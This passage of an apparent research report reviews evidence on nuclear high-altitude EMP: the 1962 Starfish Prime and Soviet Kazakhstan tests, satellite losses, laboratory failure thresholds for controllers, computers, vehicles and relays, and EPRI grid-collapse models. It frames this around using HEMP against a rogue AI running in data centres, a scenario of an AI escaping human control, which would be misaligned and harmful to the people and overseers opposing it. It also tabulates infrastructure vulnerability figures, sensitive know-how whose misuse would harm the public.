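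Vittitoe replied that most of the lights were never at risk in this way, because only certain loops had the vulnerable kind of cutout. He speculated that the pulse might have knocked out 15 per cent of the susceptible circuits, but he had to guess how many of those there were. The sceptics are probably right that the failures were minor, though wrong about their cause.

### The Soviet tests over Kazakhstan

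In October and November 1962 the Soviet Union exploded three 300-kiloton weapons at high altitude over Kazakhstan. According to The Space Review, Test 184, at 290 kilometres, appears to have caused the most trouble for civilian systems. The weapon had less than a quarter of Starfish Prime's yield but exploded over populated land instead of an ocean. Emanuelson's *Soviet Test 184* describes Kazakhstan as heavily industrialised and electrified by then, although its economy was primitive by modern standards.

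Most of the public information comes from Soviet military scientists. Major General Vladimir Loborev, the director of a defence research institute near Moscow, described the damage at a conference in 1994. In February 1995, he and Colonel Valery Kondrat'ev answered questions at Livermore through interpreters. *US-Russian meeting* (Seguine, 1995) records what they said.

The best-supported claim is that the pulse damaged an overhead telephone line about 550 kilometres long. It burnt out fuses and damaged amplifiers and the gas-filled tubes that protected the line from lightning. Some of the tubes indicated currents as high as 3,400 amperes. *Response of long lines to nuclear high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP)* (Greetsai, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 1998), an analysis of the failure in an engineering journal, also attributes it to damage to the line's protective devices. This account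 is more careful but not independent, because Loborev and others at his institute wrote it.

A second line, about 1,000 kilometres long, ran 90 centimetres underground inside a sheath of lead and steel tape. The sketch in Seguine's memo shows damaged telecommunications lines, and Savage and colleagues also describe a buried communication line, although popular accounts, such as the internet forum discussion *emp attacks on 1st world nation like the us*, often call it a power cable. Kondrat'ev said that the cable system had switched itself off and that someone had to reset it by hand. This was an upset, though the length of the line made it awkward to deal with.

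The forum discussion also includes a claim that the pulse set the Karaganda power plant on fire. Seguine's notes mention the "destruction of power supply at Karaganda", but the only detail they give is that fuses burned. They don't make clear whether the power supply was a generating station or something much smaller. Kondrat'ev mentioned fires separately, without linking them to a power plant. The claim that a whole power station burned is therefore poorly supported.

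His statement that the pulse damaged military diesel generators and electrical substations is less familiar but perhaps more important. Hospitals and data centres use diesel generators when the grid fails. Loborev had also reported in 1994 that damaged insulators caused a short circuit on a power line and that some wires fell from their poles. Both public accounts lack details an engineer would want, such as the model of generator, the number exposed and the part that failed.

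Seguine's notes have some obvious problems. They give the date as 23 October, while lists of Soviet tests put Test 184 on 22 October. They also put the slow part of the pulse at about 12 volts per metre, or 12,000 volts per kilometre, which is about 140 times the EMP Commission's recommended E3 figure of 85 volts per kilometre. A units error, perhaps by an interpreter, seems more likely than a field that strong.

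Accounts also differ on which part of the pulse damaged the overhead line. Kondrat'ev blamed the early pulse, while Savage and colleagues report that a later part was thought to have contributed. Part of the disagreement may be over terms, because Kondrat'ev's "early" pulse lasted 20 to 100 microseconds, while E1 lasts about one microsecond.

Kondrat'ev admitted that the Soviet scientists had monitored only the lines he discussed, and he presumed that other lines had suffered unreported damage. Nobody recorded how much equipment was undamaged, either. The Soviet accounts are decent evidence that the pulse caused serious failures on long lines, but they can't show what proportion of equipment would fail at a given field strength.

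### Satellites

Starfish Prime also destroyed satellites, through radiation rather than the pulse that reached the ground. The explosion released large numbers of fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt around the planet. Satellites passed through this belt repeatedly, and each pass added to the radiation dose in their electronics.

The EMP Commission counted 21 satellites that were in orbit at the time or were launched in the following weeks. Radiation damage shortened or impaired the missions of eight, and no public information is available about the other 13. Boatman counts 24 satellites and says at least a third were damaged. Emanuelson names six that failed completely within several months, including the Soviet Cosmos V and the American communications satellite Telstar I, which lasted until February 1963. The United States cancelled another planned high-altitude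 test to avoid destroying more satellites.

For its 2008 report, the commission calculated what 21 hypothetical nuclear bursts would do to modern satellites. It assumed that the satellites could withstand twice the radiation they would normally meet on their missions. In the 100-kiloton examples, the electronics of three spacecraft in low orbit (up to about 2,000 kilometres), two American observation satellites and the International Space Station, failed after 10 to 200 days. In the 500-kiloton examples they failed after one to six days, and in the largest low-latitude examples after only a few hours. One of those large bursts would also probably have killed the space station's crew.

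Satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, are much safer. Distance protects them from the initial burst of radiation, and their builders design them for a harsher natural environment. A satellite near the end of its life could still fail early, because it has already absorbed most of the radiation it can tolerate.

These estimates are very uncertain. The commission put the uncertainty in the strength and duration of the trapped radiation at a factor of ten or more, even in the best circumstances. It also looked ahead only to 2015. Boatman wrote in 2022 that there were several thousand satellites in the upper atmosphere, so a similar burst would now put far more at risk.

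The people fighting a rogue AI would be among those who lost these satellites. Governments use commercial satellites for emergency communications, weather forecasting and images of the ground, and would want all three services after a pulse damaged the telephone network. The electron belt would circle the Earth, so countries far outside the area of the pulse would lose satellites too. An undamaged satellite might still become useless if the pulse disabled its ground station, and a damaged one would need more help from the ground than usual. An AI running in data centres connected by cables would lose little computing power when a satellite failed.

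### From 1962 to modern electronics

The tests showed that a nuclear explosion in space can damage equipment on the ground more than a thousand kilometres away. The field that damaged streetlights in Honolulu was perhaps 5.6 kV/m, well below the usual benchmark. The effects on the Kazakh telephone line are further evidence that the long-range effect exists outside theory.

Most of Honolulu kept working, but it is much harder to draw conclusions from this because the field was weak, the power lines were short and the electronics were older. Equipment then relied on vacuum tubes, electromechanical switches and heavy metal cases, and the electronic controllers that now run much of a city's infrastructure were rare. In later tests for the EMP Commission, some personal computers failed at 3 to 6 kV/m, so the same pulse might do more damage in Honolulu today than it did in 1962, when it put out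 a few streetlights.

The failures that did occur are equally weak evidence that a modern city would collapse. The streetlights went out because of an unusual kind of cutout on wires that happened to run in an unfavourable direction. A modern server has no such cutout, and its designers have had to deal with everyday interference from radios and other electronics that hardly existed in 1962. We can't judge from Honolulu's experience whether the added vulnerability of smaller, more delicate circuits outweighs their better protection against interference.

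The Soviet tests don't fill the gap either. Kondrat'ev spoke of early fields between 10 and 50 kV/m, so some of the equipment in Kazakhstan may have been exposed to a pulse near the benchmark, but it too was 1962 equipment. No one has exposed a modern data centre, power grid or water system to a real high-altitude pulse of any strength.

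## Laboratory tests on control systems, computers and vehicles

Because calculations of failure are unreliable and the 1962 tests involved much older equipment, evidence about modern electronics comes mainly from laboratory tests. Engineers expose working equipment to an artificial pulse, raise the pulse's strength in steps and record the level at which something goes wrong. Many of the published figures come from tests for the EMP Commission in the early 2000s. Ordinary computers and some of the equipment that city services depend on were among the most fragile items tested.

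### Field tests and injection tests

In a field test, engineers put equipment and its cables inside a simulator that produces a brief, intense electric field. They report the result in kilovolts per metre (kV/m), the unit used for the pulse itself. In an injection test, they connect a generator to one of the equipment's ports and send in a pulse like one that would arrive along a cable. They report this result in kilovolts (kV). Nobody can convert one figure into the other without knowing which cables the equipment has and how they run.

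Savage and colleagues consider field tests the most realistic, but say engineers can rarely do them properly. The field has to cover all of a system's cables, which may stretch for hundreds of metres, and the source should be overhead to imitate a burst in space. The field also hits the measuring instruments and any other equipment nearby. Each result applies to only one arrangement of cables, so the same machine in another building might fail at a different level.

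The simulator in the EMP Commission's control-system tests produced a pulse that lasted too long, and the test space was too small for long cables. Longer pulses cause damage more easily, so the tests may have overstated the equipment's vulnerability. But shorter cables collect less of the pulse, which may have led the tests to understate it. The engineers had to use analysis and judgement to relate their results to a real pulse.

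Injection tests are much easier, but they leave out coupling, so someone has to calculate separately how much voltage would reach each port. They also usually test one port at a time, whereas HEMP would hit all of them at once. Reported voltages can be misleading too, because the generator's *open-circuit* voltage, measured with nothing connected, is higher than the voltage at the port once current flows. In an example from Savage and colleagues, a setting of 5.5 kV produced 3.2 kV at the port, so two laboratories could report quite different voltages for the same failure.

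With either kind of test, it can be hard to tell whether a machine has failed. If a pulse destroys an alarm input, the machine may carry on as if there were no alarm. A sensor circuit that has lost its accuracy still produces readings. Engineers may fire thousands of pulses in a test programme and can make only limited checks after each one, so a result of "no effect" means only that they noticed none.

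### Control systems

The commission acquired four control systems of the kinds that run power stations, power lines and fuel pipelines. Such systems contain circuit boards, chips and cable connectors, much like a desktop computer. They often sit at unattended sites in metal boxes that keep out rain and intruders but do little against the pulse. The engineers kept the four systems running as they raised the field in eight steps, and checked them after each exposure.

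Every system failed in some way, but a single exposure could damage one port on a device, make another malfunction temporarily and leave a third working normally. Some pressure sensors broke or lost the calibration data needed for correct readings.

Other equipment kept working but gave false information. At fairly low field strengths, one controller showed a switch as on when it was off, and reported normal temperatures and voltages as abnormal. An operator may act on a believable false reading, whereas a blank screen would at least show that something is wrong. An upset can also lead to physical damage. In the commission's example, a malfunctioning control system for a power station boiler could let the tubes overheat or damage the turbine blades.

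Network cables were a particular weakness. Many of the control systems communicated over Ethernet, the standard cabling of office networks, and even a low-level pulse damaged some of the network components. The engineers measured the surge on a 25-foot cable (about 8 metres) and calculated that a 200-foot cable (about 60 metres) would carry roughly seven times as much. They expected typical Ethernet cables to carry surges of about 100 to 700 amperes, and equipment in the tests had failed at the lower end of that range.

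A 700-ampere current in a network cable would last only a tiny fraction of a second, and Honolulu's small lamp cutouts survived a brief surge. The Ethernet result is more worrying because some equipment failed and many buildings have longer cables than the one tested.

An accident in California shows how much trouble an upset can cause without any damage. In November 1999, the San Diego County water authority and the local gas and electricity company could not operate critical valves remotely because a radar on a ship 25 miles offshore was interfering with the wireless links in their control systems. Both sent technicians to open and close the valves by hand, and the water authority later wrote that this had averted a potential "catastrophic failure" of its aqueduct. Unlike the radar interference, HEMP would be over almost at once, but technicians would then have far more sites to visit.

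### Traffic lights and railways

The commission tested one traffic-light controller, of a type used at about 80 per cent of signalled junctions in America. At 1 to 5 kV/m, the light jumped from green to red without showing yellow, then corrected itself after one cycle. At 5 to 10 kV/m, the controller lost its programmed timings and needed a manual reset or a repair. At 10 to 15 kV/m, either the side streets never got a green light or all the lights flashed. The engineers replaced damaged circuit cards during the test so that it could continue.

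The lights never showed green in conflicting directions, and the commission judged that all these faults would disrupt traffic less than a power cut. A traffic engineer in Colorado Springs thought crews could reset every signal in a city of 500,000 people in about a day, with enough staff. Repairs would take longer and depend on spare parts.

Railway signals looked about as fragile. The commission expected their controllers to need resetting after exposure to about 1 kV/m and to suffer permanent damage at 10 to 15 kV/m. Staff could direct trains and switch the points by hand, so the main effect would be delays.

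The estimate for locomotives is less convincing. The commission had no tests of American diesel-electric locomotives, so it started from data on computer networks, which malfunctioned from 4 to 8 kV/m and were damaged from 8 to 16 kV/m. Because a locomotive has a heavy metal body and shielded cables, the commission put the first effects above 20 to 40 kV/m. But a footnote describes a Swiss test in which fields of up to 25 kV/m repeatedly burnt out important control electronics deep inside an 80-ton electric locomotive, so a large metal body evidently doesn't guarantee protection. The commission considered the older American locomotives, about a fifth of the total in 2008, immune because they had no electronics in their critical controls.

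### Cars and trucks

Vehicles withstood the pulse much better than the traffic lights did. The commission's engineers exposed 37 cars, built between 1986 and 2002, to fields of up to about 50 kV/m. Three stalled at about 30 kV/m or above, and in a real event their drivers would have to restart them. One car needed repairs to its dashboard electronics, 25 had nuisance faults such as blinking dashboard lights, and eight showed no effect.

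Trucks were slightly more vulnerable than cars. Of 18 trucks, ranging from pickups to large diesel tractors, three stalled. Two of these restarted immediately and the third needed a tow to a garage. Another ten had minor faults that went away on their own, and five showed no effect. The commission expected few problems below about 25 kV/m for cars and 12 kV/m for trucks.

The engineers also exposed vehicles that were switched off, and none showed any effect afterwards. Most vehicles are parked at any given moment, so this result suggests that many ambulances and delivery trucks would still work after a pulse.

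However, the car tests probably understate what a strong field would do. The engineers stopped testing a car as soon as it showed any anomaly, even a temporary one. If a car's dashboard lights blinked at a moderate field strength, it was not tested at a stronger one, so nobody knows whether it would have stalled. Only the eight cars without faults definitely went through the whole series. The figure of about 8 per cent of cars stalling at high field strengths is best read as a minimum for this sample.

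The sample is also old. Cars already had as many as 100 microprocessors by 2008, and the commission thought that stricter standards against electrical interference had partly offset the extra electronics. It is hard to say whether they still do. A modern electric car has a long cable attached while charging, which none of the ordinary cars in the test had.

The commission expected crashes to damage many more vehicles than the pulse itself, because if even a few vehicles stall suddenly in heavy traffic, other drivers can crash into them. It also pointed out that service stations need electricity to pump fuel, and few of them had generators.

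### Computers and industrial controllers

Savage and colleagues give the most detailed account of the injection tests. Their fast pulse reached its peak in 5 billionths of a second and lasted 50 billionths, similar to the surge E1 produces on a cable. They also used a slow pulse lasting 50 millionths of a second.

The tests used an ordinary desktop computer with a small Ethernet switch, a box that connects computers to one another. At 2 to 2.5 kV, a pulse entering one port of the switch stopped all eight ports from communicating until someone turned the switch off and on again. The computer's network connections failed at 4.5 to 5 kV and worked again after a restart. The computer's mains plug showed no problems, and its telephone modem survived the maximum of 8 kV.

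The computer's weakest point was its serial port, an old type of connector for modems and industrial equipment, which failed at 750 volts. Elsewhere, Savage and colleagues say a computer's communications port fails at about 500 volts. Both figures may well come from the same test, one being the generator's setting and the other the voltage at the port. The commission also found that serial ports were particularly fragile and desktop computers were among the most vulnerable equipment it tested.

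Office computers now rarely have anything plugged into a serial port, but plenty of industrial equipment still uses serial connections. The lowest failure level for a computer in these tests may therefore be more relevant to a pumping station than to a data centre.

The industrial controllers were fragile too. These small computers, called programmable logic controllers, read sensors and operate valves, motors and switches. One model, suitable for running a pipeline remotely, became less accurate as the pulses through one of its output ports grew stronger, until the output failed completely at 1 kV. Negative pulses made its network port malfunction at 3 kV and broke it at 4.5 kV, while positive pulses of the same size had no effect. Pulses into its serial port damaged a different circuit card, probably because the current had no clean path back to the generator.

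A cheaper controller with a plastic case had a network port that survived up to 7 kV. But a slow 600 V pulse destroyed all its analogue outputs, which send varying voltages to other equipment. After some upsets, a restart wasn't enough, and someone had to reload the controller's program. At an unattended site, the technician would need a working laptop and the right copy of the program.

These differences depended largely on where the surge sparked. Air breaks down at about 1 kV for each millimetre between two conductors, although a very short pulse may need a higher voltage. A spark across the connector can divert the current before it reaches anything delicate, but if the spark jumps deeper inside, the current may flow through a chip and destroy it. One network device had small gaps on its circuit board to make the spark jump where the current enters, which is a very cheap form of protection.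 Details like this can matter more than whether a computer is an office or industrial model.

### Testing with the power on

Testing equipment with its normal power supply on can give quite different results, because that power can add to the damage, as it did in the Honolulu streetlights. The commission found the same effect in the insulators that hold up local power lines. Earlier studies had suggested that the pulse would rarely harm them, but with the power on, current followed the spark and destroyed some insulators. The engineers tested too few to estimate what share would fail.

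Idaho National Laboratory's *Strategies, Protections, and Mitigations for the Electric Grid from Electromagnetic Pulse Effects* (2016) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that there were "more unknowns than knowns". Many tests had used unpowered equipment or only small set-ups, and most of the sources were decades old and left out modern grid technology. In tests from the 1970s and 1980s, most consumer devices malfunctioned, including mobile radios, computers and early cellular phones, but the researchers recorded the test levels too poorly for the results to be usable now.

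Heavy electrical equipment can withstand far higher voltages than electronics. Idaho National Laboratory describes 1998 tests of 19 small, unprotected distribution transformers, the kind that supply streets and houses. About a third failed, at 250 to 300 kV. A computer port that fails at 5 kV is some fifty times more sensitive, though it would normally be on a much shorter cable.

### The dispute over protective relays

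The longest argument about equipment tests concerns protective relays, which detect faults on power lines and disconnect the lines before the faults can damage expensive equipment. The American grid has more than a million relays, and if many failed at once, they could help bring it down.

Savage and colleagues tested two older relays, which work with moving parts and contain no chips, at up to 8 kV and found only minor sparking. They also tested a modern relay, which is a small computer. Most of its ports were well protected and no fast pulse damaged it, but a 3.2 kV pulse through a serial port disrupted several of its functions until the engineers turned it off and on. Slow pulses were more destructive, and one of only a few hundred volts broke the port that receives the relay's time signal.

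In April 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) released the results of a three-year study of the transmission system. Slides from EPRI (2019) show that it injected pulses into relays at its laboratory in Knoxville and exposed them to fields in Charlotte. According to the trade magazine T&D World, the researchers modelled the electrical stress that relays might face, tested relays to find the levels that caused damage or disruption, and then combined the two. Transformer Technology's *EPRI report reveals existing tech would protect U.S. grid against electromagnetic pulses* (2019) reports that relays were generally resilient when the field acted on them directly. Surges through their cables could still disrupt or damage substation equipment.

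The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force replied within months with its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report*, also published by OTH Journal. The review collected objections from military, government, academic and industry specialists. They wrote that the EMP Commission's tests had found upsets and some damage from about 3 to 5 kV, while EPRI's relays malfunctioned at 15 to 80 kV. If the lower figures were right, EPRI could have greatly underestimated how many relays would fail.

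The task force's main complaint was that EPRI had not disclosed which relays it tested or worked out how common each model was on the grid. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether EPRI happened to choose tough models. The task force also objected to EPRI's choice of a burst at 200 kilometres, saying this reduced the peak field by about 65 per cent compared with a burst at 75 kilometres. The burst height would affect the estimate of how many relays fail, but it can't explain why relays in a laboratory withstood a higher voltage.

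The two sets of tests disagree less than it appears from the headline numbers. The relay that Savage and colleagues describe suffered a temporary upset at 3.2 kV, and only slow pulses damaged it. The commission called electronic relays the most robust of the electronic devices it tested. Some of the gap may also come from how the laboratories reported voltage. EPRI's generator could reach 80 kV with nothing connected, so the 15 kV EPRI reported may be an open-circuit voltage. If the 3.2 kV in Savage and colleagues' test is the voltage at the port, their generator was set higher, perhaps to 5.5 kV as in their example. The ratio between the two laboratories' voltages would then be just under three instead of nearly five.

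The port tested and the age of the relays could account for the rest of the difference. Savage and colleagues caused their upset through a serial port, while most of the relay's other ports had protection. The two test programmes were more than a decade apart, and manufacturers may have improved their relays in that time. The task force also acknowledged that some of EPRI's results agreed with recent studies supported by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body responsible for nuclear-effects research. EPRI's higher figure may well be right for the relays it tested, but there is no good way to know how many other relays the figure applies to.

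The remaining difference still matters because some cables could collect enough voltage to disturb one group's relay but not the other's. Savage and colleagues calculated that a 100-metre control cable lying on the ground would collect an average of 380 to 780 volts, depending on the height of the burst, which is too little to disturb a relay by either group's figures. A vertical cable only 4 metres long would collect an average of 1.2 to 4 kV, which approaches or exceeds the level at which their relay malfunctioned but is far below EPRI's figure. The most exposed cables could carry tens of kilovolts and threaten either kind of relay.

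EPRI estimated that about 5 per cent of the line terminals in a regional grid could have a damaged or disrupted relay in its standard case, and about 15 per cent with a stronger field. In a later paper, EPRI said that substations needed more protection. Randy Horton, its technical expert on the subject, told EPRI Journal in *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that he didn't want people to think EPRI had solved the problem. He said that HEMP "would hit everything" and that his team had so far studied only the transmission system.

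Later researchers have moved towards more realistic set-ups. *Testing Protective Relays and Power Generation Control Systems to HEMP* (Rooney, Bollen and colleagues, 2020) extended the work from relays to the controls of power stations. *HEMP Testing of Substation Yard Circuit Breaker Control and Protective Relay Circuits* describes a method developed by Sandia National Laboratories and the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories. It tests two Schweitzer relays as part of a substation's circuits, taking account of the cables in the yard. This could help to overcome the limits of field tests with unrealistically short cables and injection tests with no real cables.

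### Do computers fail before the things people need?

Using HEMP against an AI would be more attractive if computers failed at levels too low to harm water, transport and power systems, but the published failure levels give little evidence that they do. The table lists field strengths in kV/m and injected voltages in kV, which can't be compared directly.

| Equipment | Test | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
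| Traffic-light controller | Field | 1–5 kV/m | Skips yellow, then recovers |
| Traffic-light controller | Field | 10–15 kV/m | Damage, or flashing until reset |
| Computer networks | Field | 4–8 kV/m | First malfunctions |
| Computer networks | Field | 8–16 kV/m | Damage |
| Trucks, running | Field | Above about 12 kV/m | Mostly minor faults; 3 of 18 stalled |
| Cars, running | Field | About 30 kV/m or above | 3 of 37 stalled |
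| Cars and trucks, switched off | Field | Up to about 50 kV/m | No effect |
| Desktop computer, serial port | Injection | 0.75 kV | Damage |
| Desktop computer, network port | Injection | 4.5–5 kV | Stops until restarted |
| Ethernet switch | Injection | 2–2.5 kV | Stops until reset |
| Pipeline controller, output port | Injection | 1 kV | Damage |
| Pipeline controller, network port | Injection | 3 kV | Upset |
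| Pipeline controller, network port | Injection | 4.5 kV | Damage |
| Electronic relay (Savage and colleagues) | Injection | 3.2 kV | Stops working properly until restarted |
| Electronic relays (EPRI, as the task force reports) | Injection | 15–80 kV | Malfunction |
| Relays with moving parts | Injection | Up to 8 kV | No failure |

Computer networks and a traffic-light controller are damaged in almost the same range of field strengths, but the controller starts to malfunction at a much lower field strength than the networks do. In the injection tests, the pipeline controller's network port broke at about the voltage that only forced the desktop computer to restart. No level in the table would disable the computers but leave the industrial controllers working. Most vehicles, however, would still run after a pulse strong enough to damage a computer network.

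Weaker fields would mostly cause upsets. Computer networks begin to malfunction at about 5 kV/m, the average field in Savage and colleagues' example with a 50 kV/m peak, but damage starts at higher fields. Many computers across much of the exposed area might therefore need only a restart, unless they had unusually long cables. However, some personal computers in the commission's tests failed at 3 to 6 kV/m, so there is no sharp boundary between upset and damage.

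The commission ran the tests to find the pulse level at which a noticeable share of the equipment began to fail, because losing even a few per cent of the relays could seriously disrupt the grid. Someone trying to stop an AI spread over many computers might have to disable nearly all of them, and the level at which the first few fail is a poor guide to the level needed for that.

The commission's rough rule was that doubling the peak field increased the damage about tenfold. If 1 per cent of the computers in an area failed at 5 kV/m, for example, about 10 per cent would fail at 10 kV/m. That could be disastrous for a grid, but nine-tenths of the computers would still work. The rule can't hold at much higher fields, since no more than 100 per cent can fail, and the commission warned that the relationship varied between kinds of device.

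The computers in the injection tests were desktop machines, and the tests ended long before anyone built the AI accelerators (specialised processors) that run today's leading models. A server in a metal rack may be better shielded than a desktop computer. Its longer connections may also run through optical fibre, which doesn't pick up the pulse, although the electronics at each end still need power. But a data centre also relies on cooling and power equipment with its own industrial controllers, which might fail before the servers do.

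The vehicle tests are an equally rough guide to drones and robots. A small drone has short wires, like a car, but it often has a plastic body instead of a metal one, and its radio antenna is designed to collect electromagnetic energy. A factory robot is fixed in place and connected to a control cabinet by power and data cables, so it probably resembles the control systems that failed in the simulator more than the parked cars that survived.

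## Models of the power grid, and what solar storms add

Engineers use computer models to study whether a whole grid would fail, because tests on single devices can't show how thousands of generators, power lines, transformers and relays would react to one another within seconds. A blackout would deprive a rogue AI of power wherever it lacked generators or batteries, but it would do the same to waterworks and hospitals. EPRI and its critics agree that a single high-altitude burst could black out a region of the United States. They disagree about how much equipment it would ruin and how long the power would stay off.

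### From a slow current to a blackout

In the models, E1 arrives first and may disable protective relays and electronic controls. A damaged or malfunctioning relay may fail to disconnect a faulty line or may disconnect a healthy one. E3 follows within seconds and drives an almost steady current along the transmission lines. The current enters and leaves the network through the earthed windings of large transformers.

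This current pushes a transformer's iron core to its magnetic limit during part of every cycle, an effect called part-cycle saturation. Saturation heats the transformer, adds distortions called harmonics to the alternating current, and makes the transformer draw much more reactive power.

Reactive power flows into the magnetic fields of motors and transformers and back out again during each cycle. It does no useful work overall, but the voltage falls if generators and other equipment can't supply enough of it. EPRI's *Magnetohydrodynamic Electromagnetic Pulse Assessment of the Continental U.S. Electric Grid* (2017) gives a formula for the extra demand. In everyday units it comes to

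Q ≈ 1.22 × K × V × I

where Q is the extra reactive power in kilovars, V is the voltage in kilovolts and I is the steady current in each phase, in amperes. K depends on the type of transformer. EPRI set it at 1.8 for transformers above 400 kilovolts and 1.5 for the rest. A 500-kilovolt transformer with 100 amperes of steady current would therefore draw about 110,000 extra kilovars. A large generator can supply a few hundred thousand, so a handful of saturated transformers could absorb its whole reactive output.

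Generators can raise their output for a while before limiters cut it back to protect them. EPRI assumed a 20-second delay for generators whose limiters it had no data on. As the voltage drops, relays disconnect some generators and lines, which leaves less support for the rest and can lead to a voltage collapse. This can happen without damaging equipment, in which case the collapse would be an upset of the whole grid, and operators could restart it.

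### Simulating a voltage collapse

EPRI and the software company PowerWorld simulated this process for the Eastern, Western and Texas Interconnections, the three large networks that supply the continental United States. They tried 11 hypothetical bursts, one at a time, each with a peak E3 field of 24 volts per kilometre, the figure from the 1985 Oak Ridge report. Each simulation covered 112 seconds. At each step the program calculated the steady currents, the reactive power that the transformers drew, the resulting voltages, and which lines and generators would disconnect.

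The voltage collapsed in five of the 11 cases. EPRI estimated that each collapse would cover several states or more, but less than the whole Eastern or Western Interconnection. In two other cases, a smaller collapse over an area no bigger than a state was possible. No case produced a nationwide blackout. In two cases the collapse came after about eight seconds, long before the later stage of E3 peaked at 60 seconds. EPRI concluded that operators would be too slow to prevent a collapse by hand.

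In each of the four milder cases, between about 5,800 and 12,000 megawatts of generation disconnected, more than the demand that disconnected with it. The grid's frequency was still falling when the simulation ended. Automatic systems would then have had to raise generation or cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Those systems are electronic and E1 could have damaged them, but the simulation left out all damage from E1 and E2.

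EPRI chose the 11 locations, so the result of five in 11 isn't a probability. EPRI also couldn't calculate a voltage collapse directly. When the program could no longer solve its equations, EPRI checked the data and the model for errors, and if it found none, it took the failure as a sign that the voltage had collapsed. *Measuring and Analyzing Effects of HEMP Simulation on Synthetic Power Grids* (2023) warns that such failures can also result from the size of the event and the complexity of the model, and that they limit what researchers can learn about E3.

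However, most of what EPRI left out would make a collapse more likely. It ignored harmonics, which can cause relays to disconnect healthy equipment. When it used simpler models that didn't include generators disconnecting or motors reacting to low voltage, the effects looked much milder. Earlier studies that used such models may have underestimated the effects.

### How many transformers would overheat

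A grid can recover from a voltage collapse fairly quickly if its large transformers survive. Pessimists expect many of them to be lost, and EPRI Journal's *From Doomsday to Reality* (2017) describes one prediction in which hundreds overheat and fail, causing blackouts lasting months or even years. EPRI accepts part of this reasoning. Horton (2017) told the federal energy regulator in *The Potential for Long-Term and Large-Scale Disruptions to the Bulk–Power System* that losing hundreds of transformers could make a timely recovery impossible. The dispute is mainly over whether one burst would destroy that many.

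Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions. In a 1993 report, Oak Ridge National Laboratory predicted no significant damage to large transformers. In a 2010 report, Metatech, which also published Savage and colleagues' study of E1, predicted damage to as many as 100, depending on the location of the burst.

EPRI's first transformer study, in February 2017, used the same 11 locations and 24 volts per kilometre as its voltage simulation. Hundreds or thousands of transformers received more than 75 amperes per phase, the level at which an American reliability standard calls for further assessment. Yet Horton reported that only 3 to 14 were at risk of heat damage. Metal parts take time to heat up, and E3 lasts only minutes.

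EPRI repeated the calculation with more transformer designs in its *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022). It assumed that each transformer's oil started at 80°C, roughly what a heavily loaded transformer would reach on a very hot day. EPRI didn't know the design of each transformer on the grid, so it calculated the temperature at the hottest point for 89 designs and used the highest. It then compared that temperature with limits of 140°C to 200°C, depending on the part and the transformer's condition.

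The condition of each transformer was also unknown. EPRI assumed that 36 per cent were in the best category, 25 per cent in the middle one and 39 per cent in the worst. The expected number at risk was

N = 0.36 × N₁ + 0.25 × N₂ + 0.39 × N₃

where N₁ is the number that would exceed the limits if every transformer were in the best condition, and N₂ and N₃ are the same for the middle and worst conditions. The results below give the range across the 11 locations.

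| EPRI calculation | Peak E3 field (V/km) | Transformers at risk from one burst |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Oak Ridge field | 24 | 3–14 |
| 2019, Los Alamos field | 35 | 3–21 |
| 2022, Los Alamos field, more designs | 35 | 13–49 |
| 2022, Department of Energy peak, current threats | 25 | 0–1 |
| 2022, Department of Energy peak, possible future threats | 50 | 2–8 |

A single design caused nearly all of the increase from 2019 to 2022. When EPRI removed it, the range for the Los Alamos field went back to 3–21. Few, if any, real grids have transformers that all behave like the worst of 89 designs, so 49 is probably too high for that field. The transformers' condition also affected the range, which would have been 0–11 if every transformer had been in the best category, even with the worst design included.

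Even 49 is a small number on a grid with tens of thousands of large transformers, but how serious the loss would be also depends on where they are. Several failures around one city could be worse than the same number spread over ten states. The 2017 study found that the transformers at risk were scattered. The 2022 study didn't examine how the grid would run after such losses.

### Why the peak field can mislead

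One of the main differences between optimists and pessimists is the E3 field they assume. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force objected that EPRI's 2019 study used 35 volts per kilometre, only 41 per cent of the EMP Commission's 85. It accused EPRI of passing over a figure based on Soviet tests and so understating how many transformers would be damaged.

The US government settled on lower figures than the commission's. In *Physical Characteristics of HEMP Waveform Benchmarks*, a memo to the National Security Council, then Secretary of Energy Brouillette (2021) recommended standard pulses for civilian agencies and companies. According to EPRI, the memo put the peak of the later, longer stage of E3 at 25 volts per kilometre for current threats and 50 for possible future ones. EPRI also wrote the U.S. Department of Energy's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023),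 which explains how to use these pulses.

But a higher peak doesn't necessarily damage more transformers. In EPRI's update, at most eight transformers were at risk under the Department of Energy's peak of 50 volts per kilometre, while up to 49 were at risk under the Los Alamos peak of 35. The Department of Energy's memo didn't specify how the field varied from place to place, so EPRI took that pattern from the EMP Commission's work. In that pattern, only an area of about 1,000 square kilometres, less than 40 kilometres across, receives the peak. The Los Alamos field stays strong over a much larger region, and its direction changes with time.

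This weakens the task force's argument, because the commission's pattern turned out to be milder for transformers than the one it had criticised EPRI for using. But it doesn't refute the argument, because EPRI stopped at 50 volts per kilometre. Doubling the peak from 25 to 50 had raised the worst result from one transformer to eight, so a run at 85 could well give a much larger number. Local geology also complicates the comparison, because the same burst produces a stronger field where the rock below conducts poorly.

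*EMP/GMD Phase 0 Report* (Rivera, Backhaus and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the earlier work for Los Alamos National Laboratory. It described the EMP Commission's report, the Metatech studies and the solar storm standard for the American grid with the same general sequence of steps, from estimating the hazard to recommending protection. Since their methods were broadly similar, their very different conclusions probably come mostly from their starting assumptions.

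### Adding the damage from E1

Much of the concern in the EMP Commission's 2008 report was about electronics such as relays, so a model that leaves out E1 can't show whether the commission's main worry was justified.

In its combined study of April 2019, EPRI tried to include both E1 and E3. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton 2019) lists the assumed peak fields as 25 kV/m for E1 in the standard case, 50 kV/m for E1 in the stronger case, and 35 volts per kilometre for E3. In EPRI's models, cables picked up higher voltages than the researchers had expected, and in its laboratory, relays failed at lower voltages than expected when the pulse came through their wiring.

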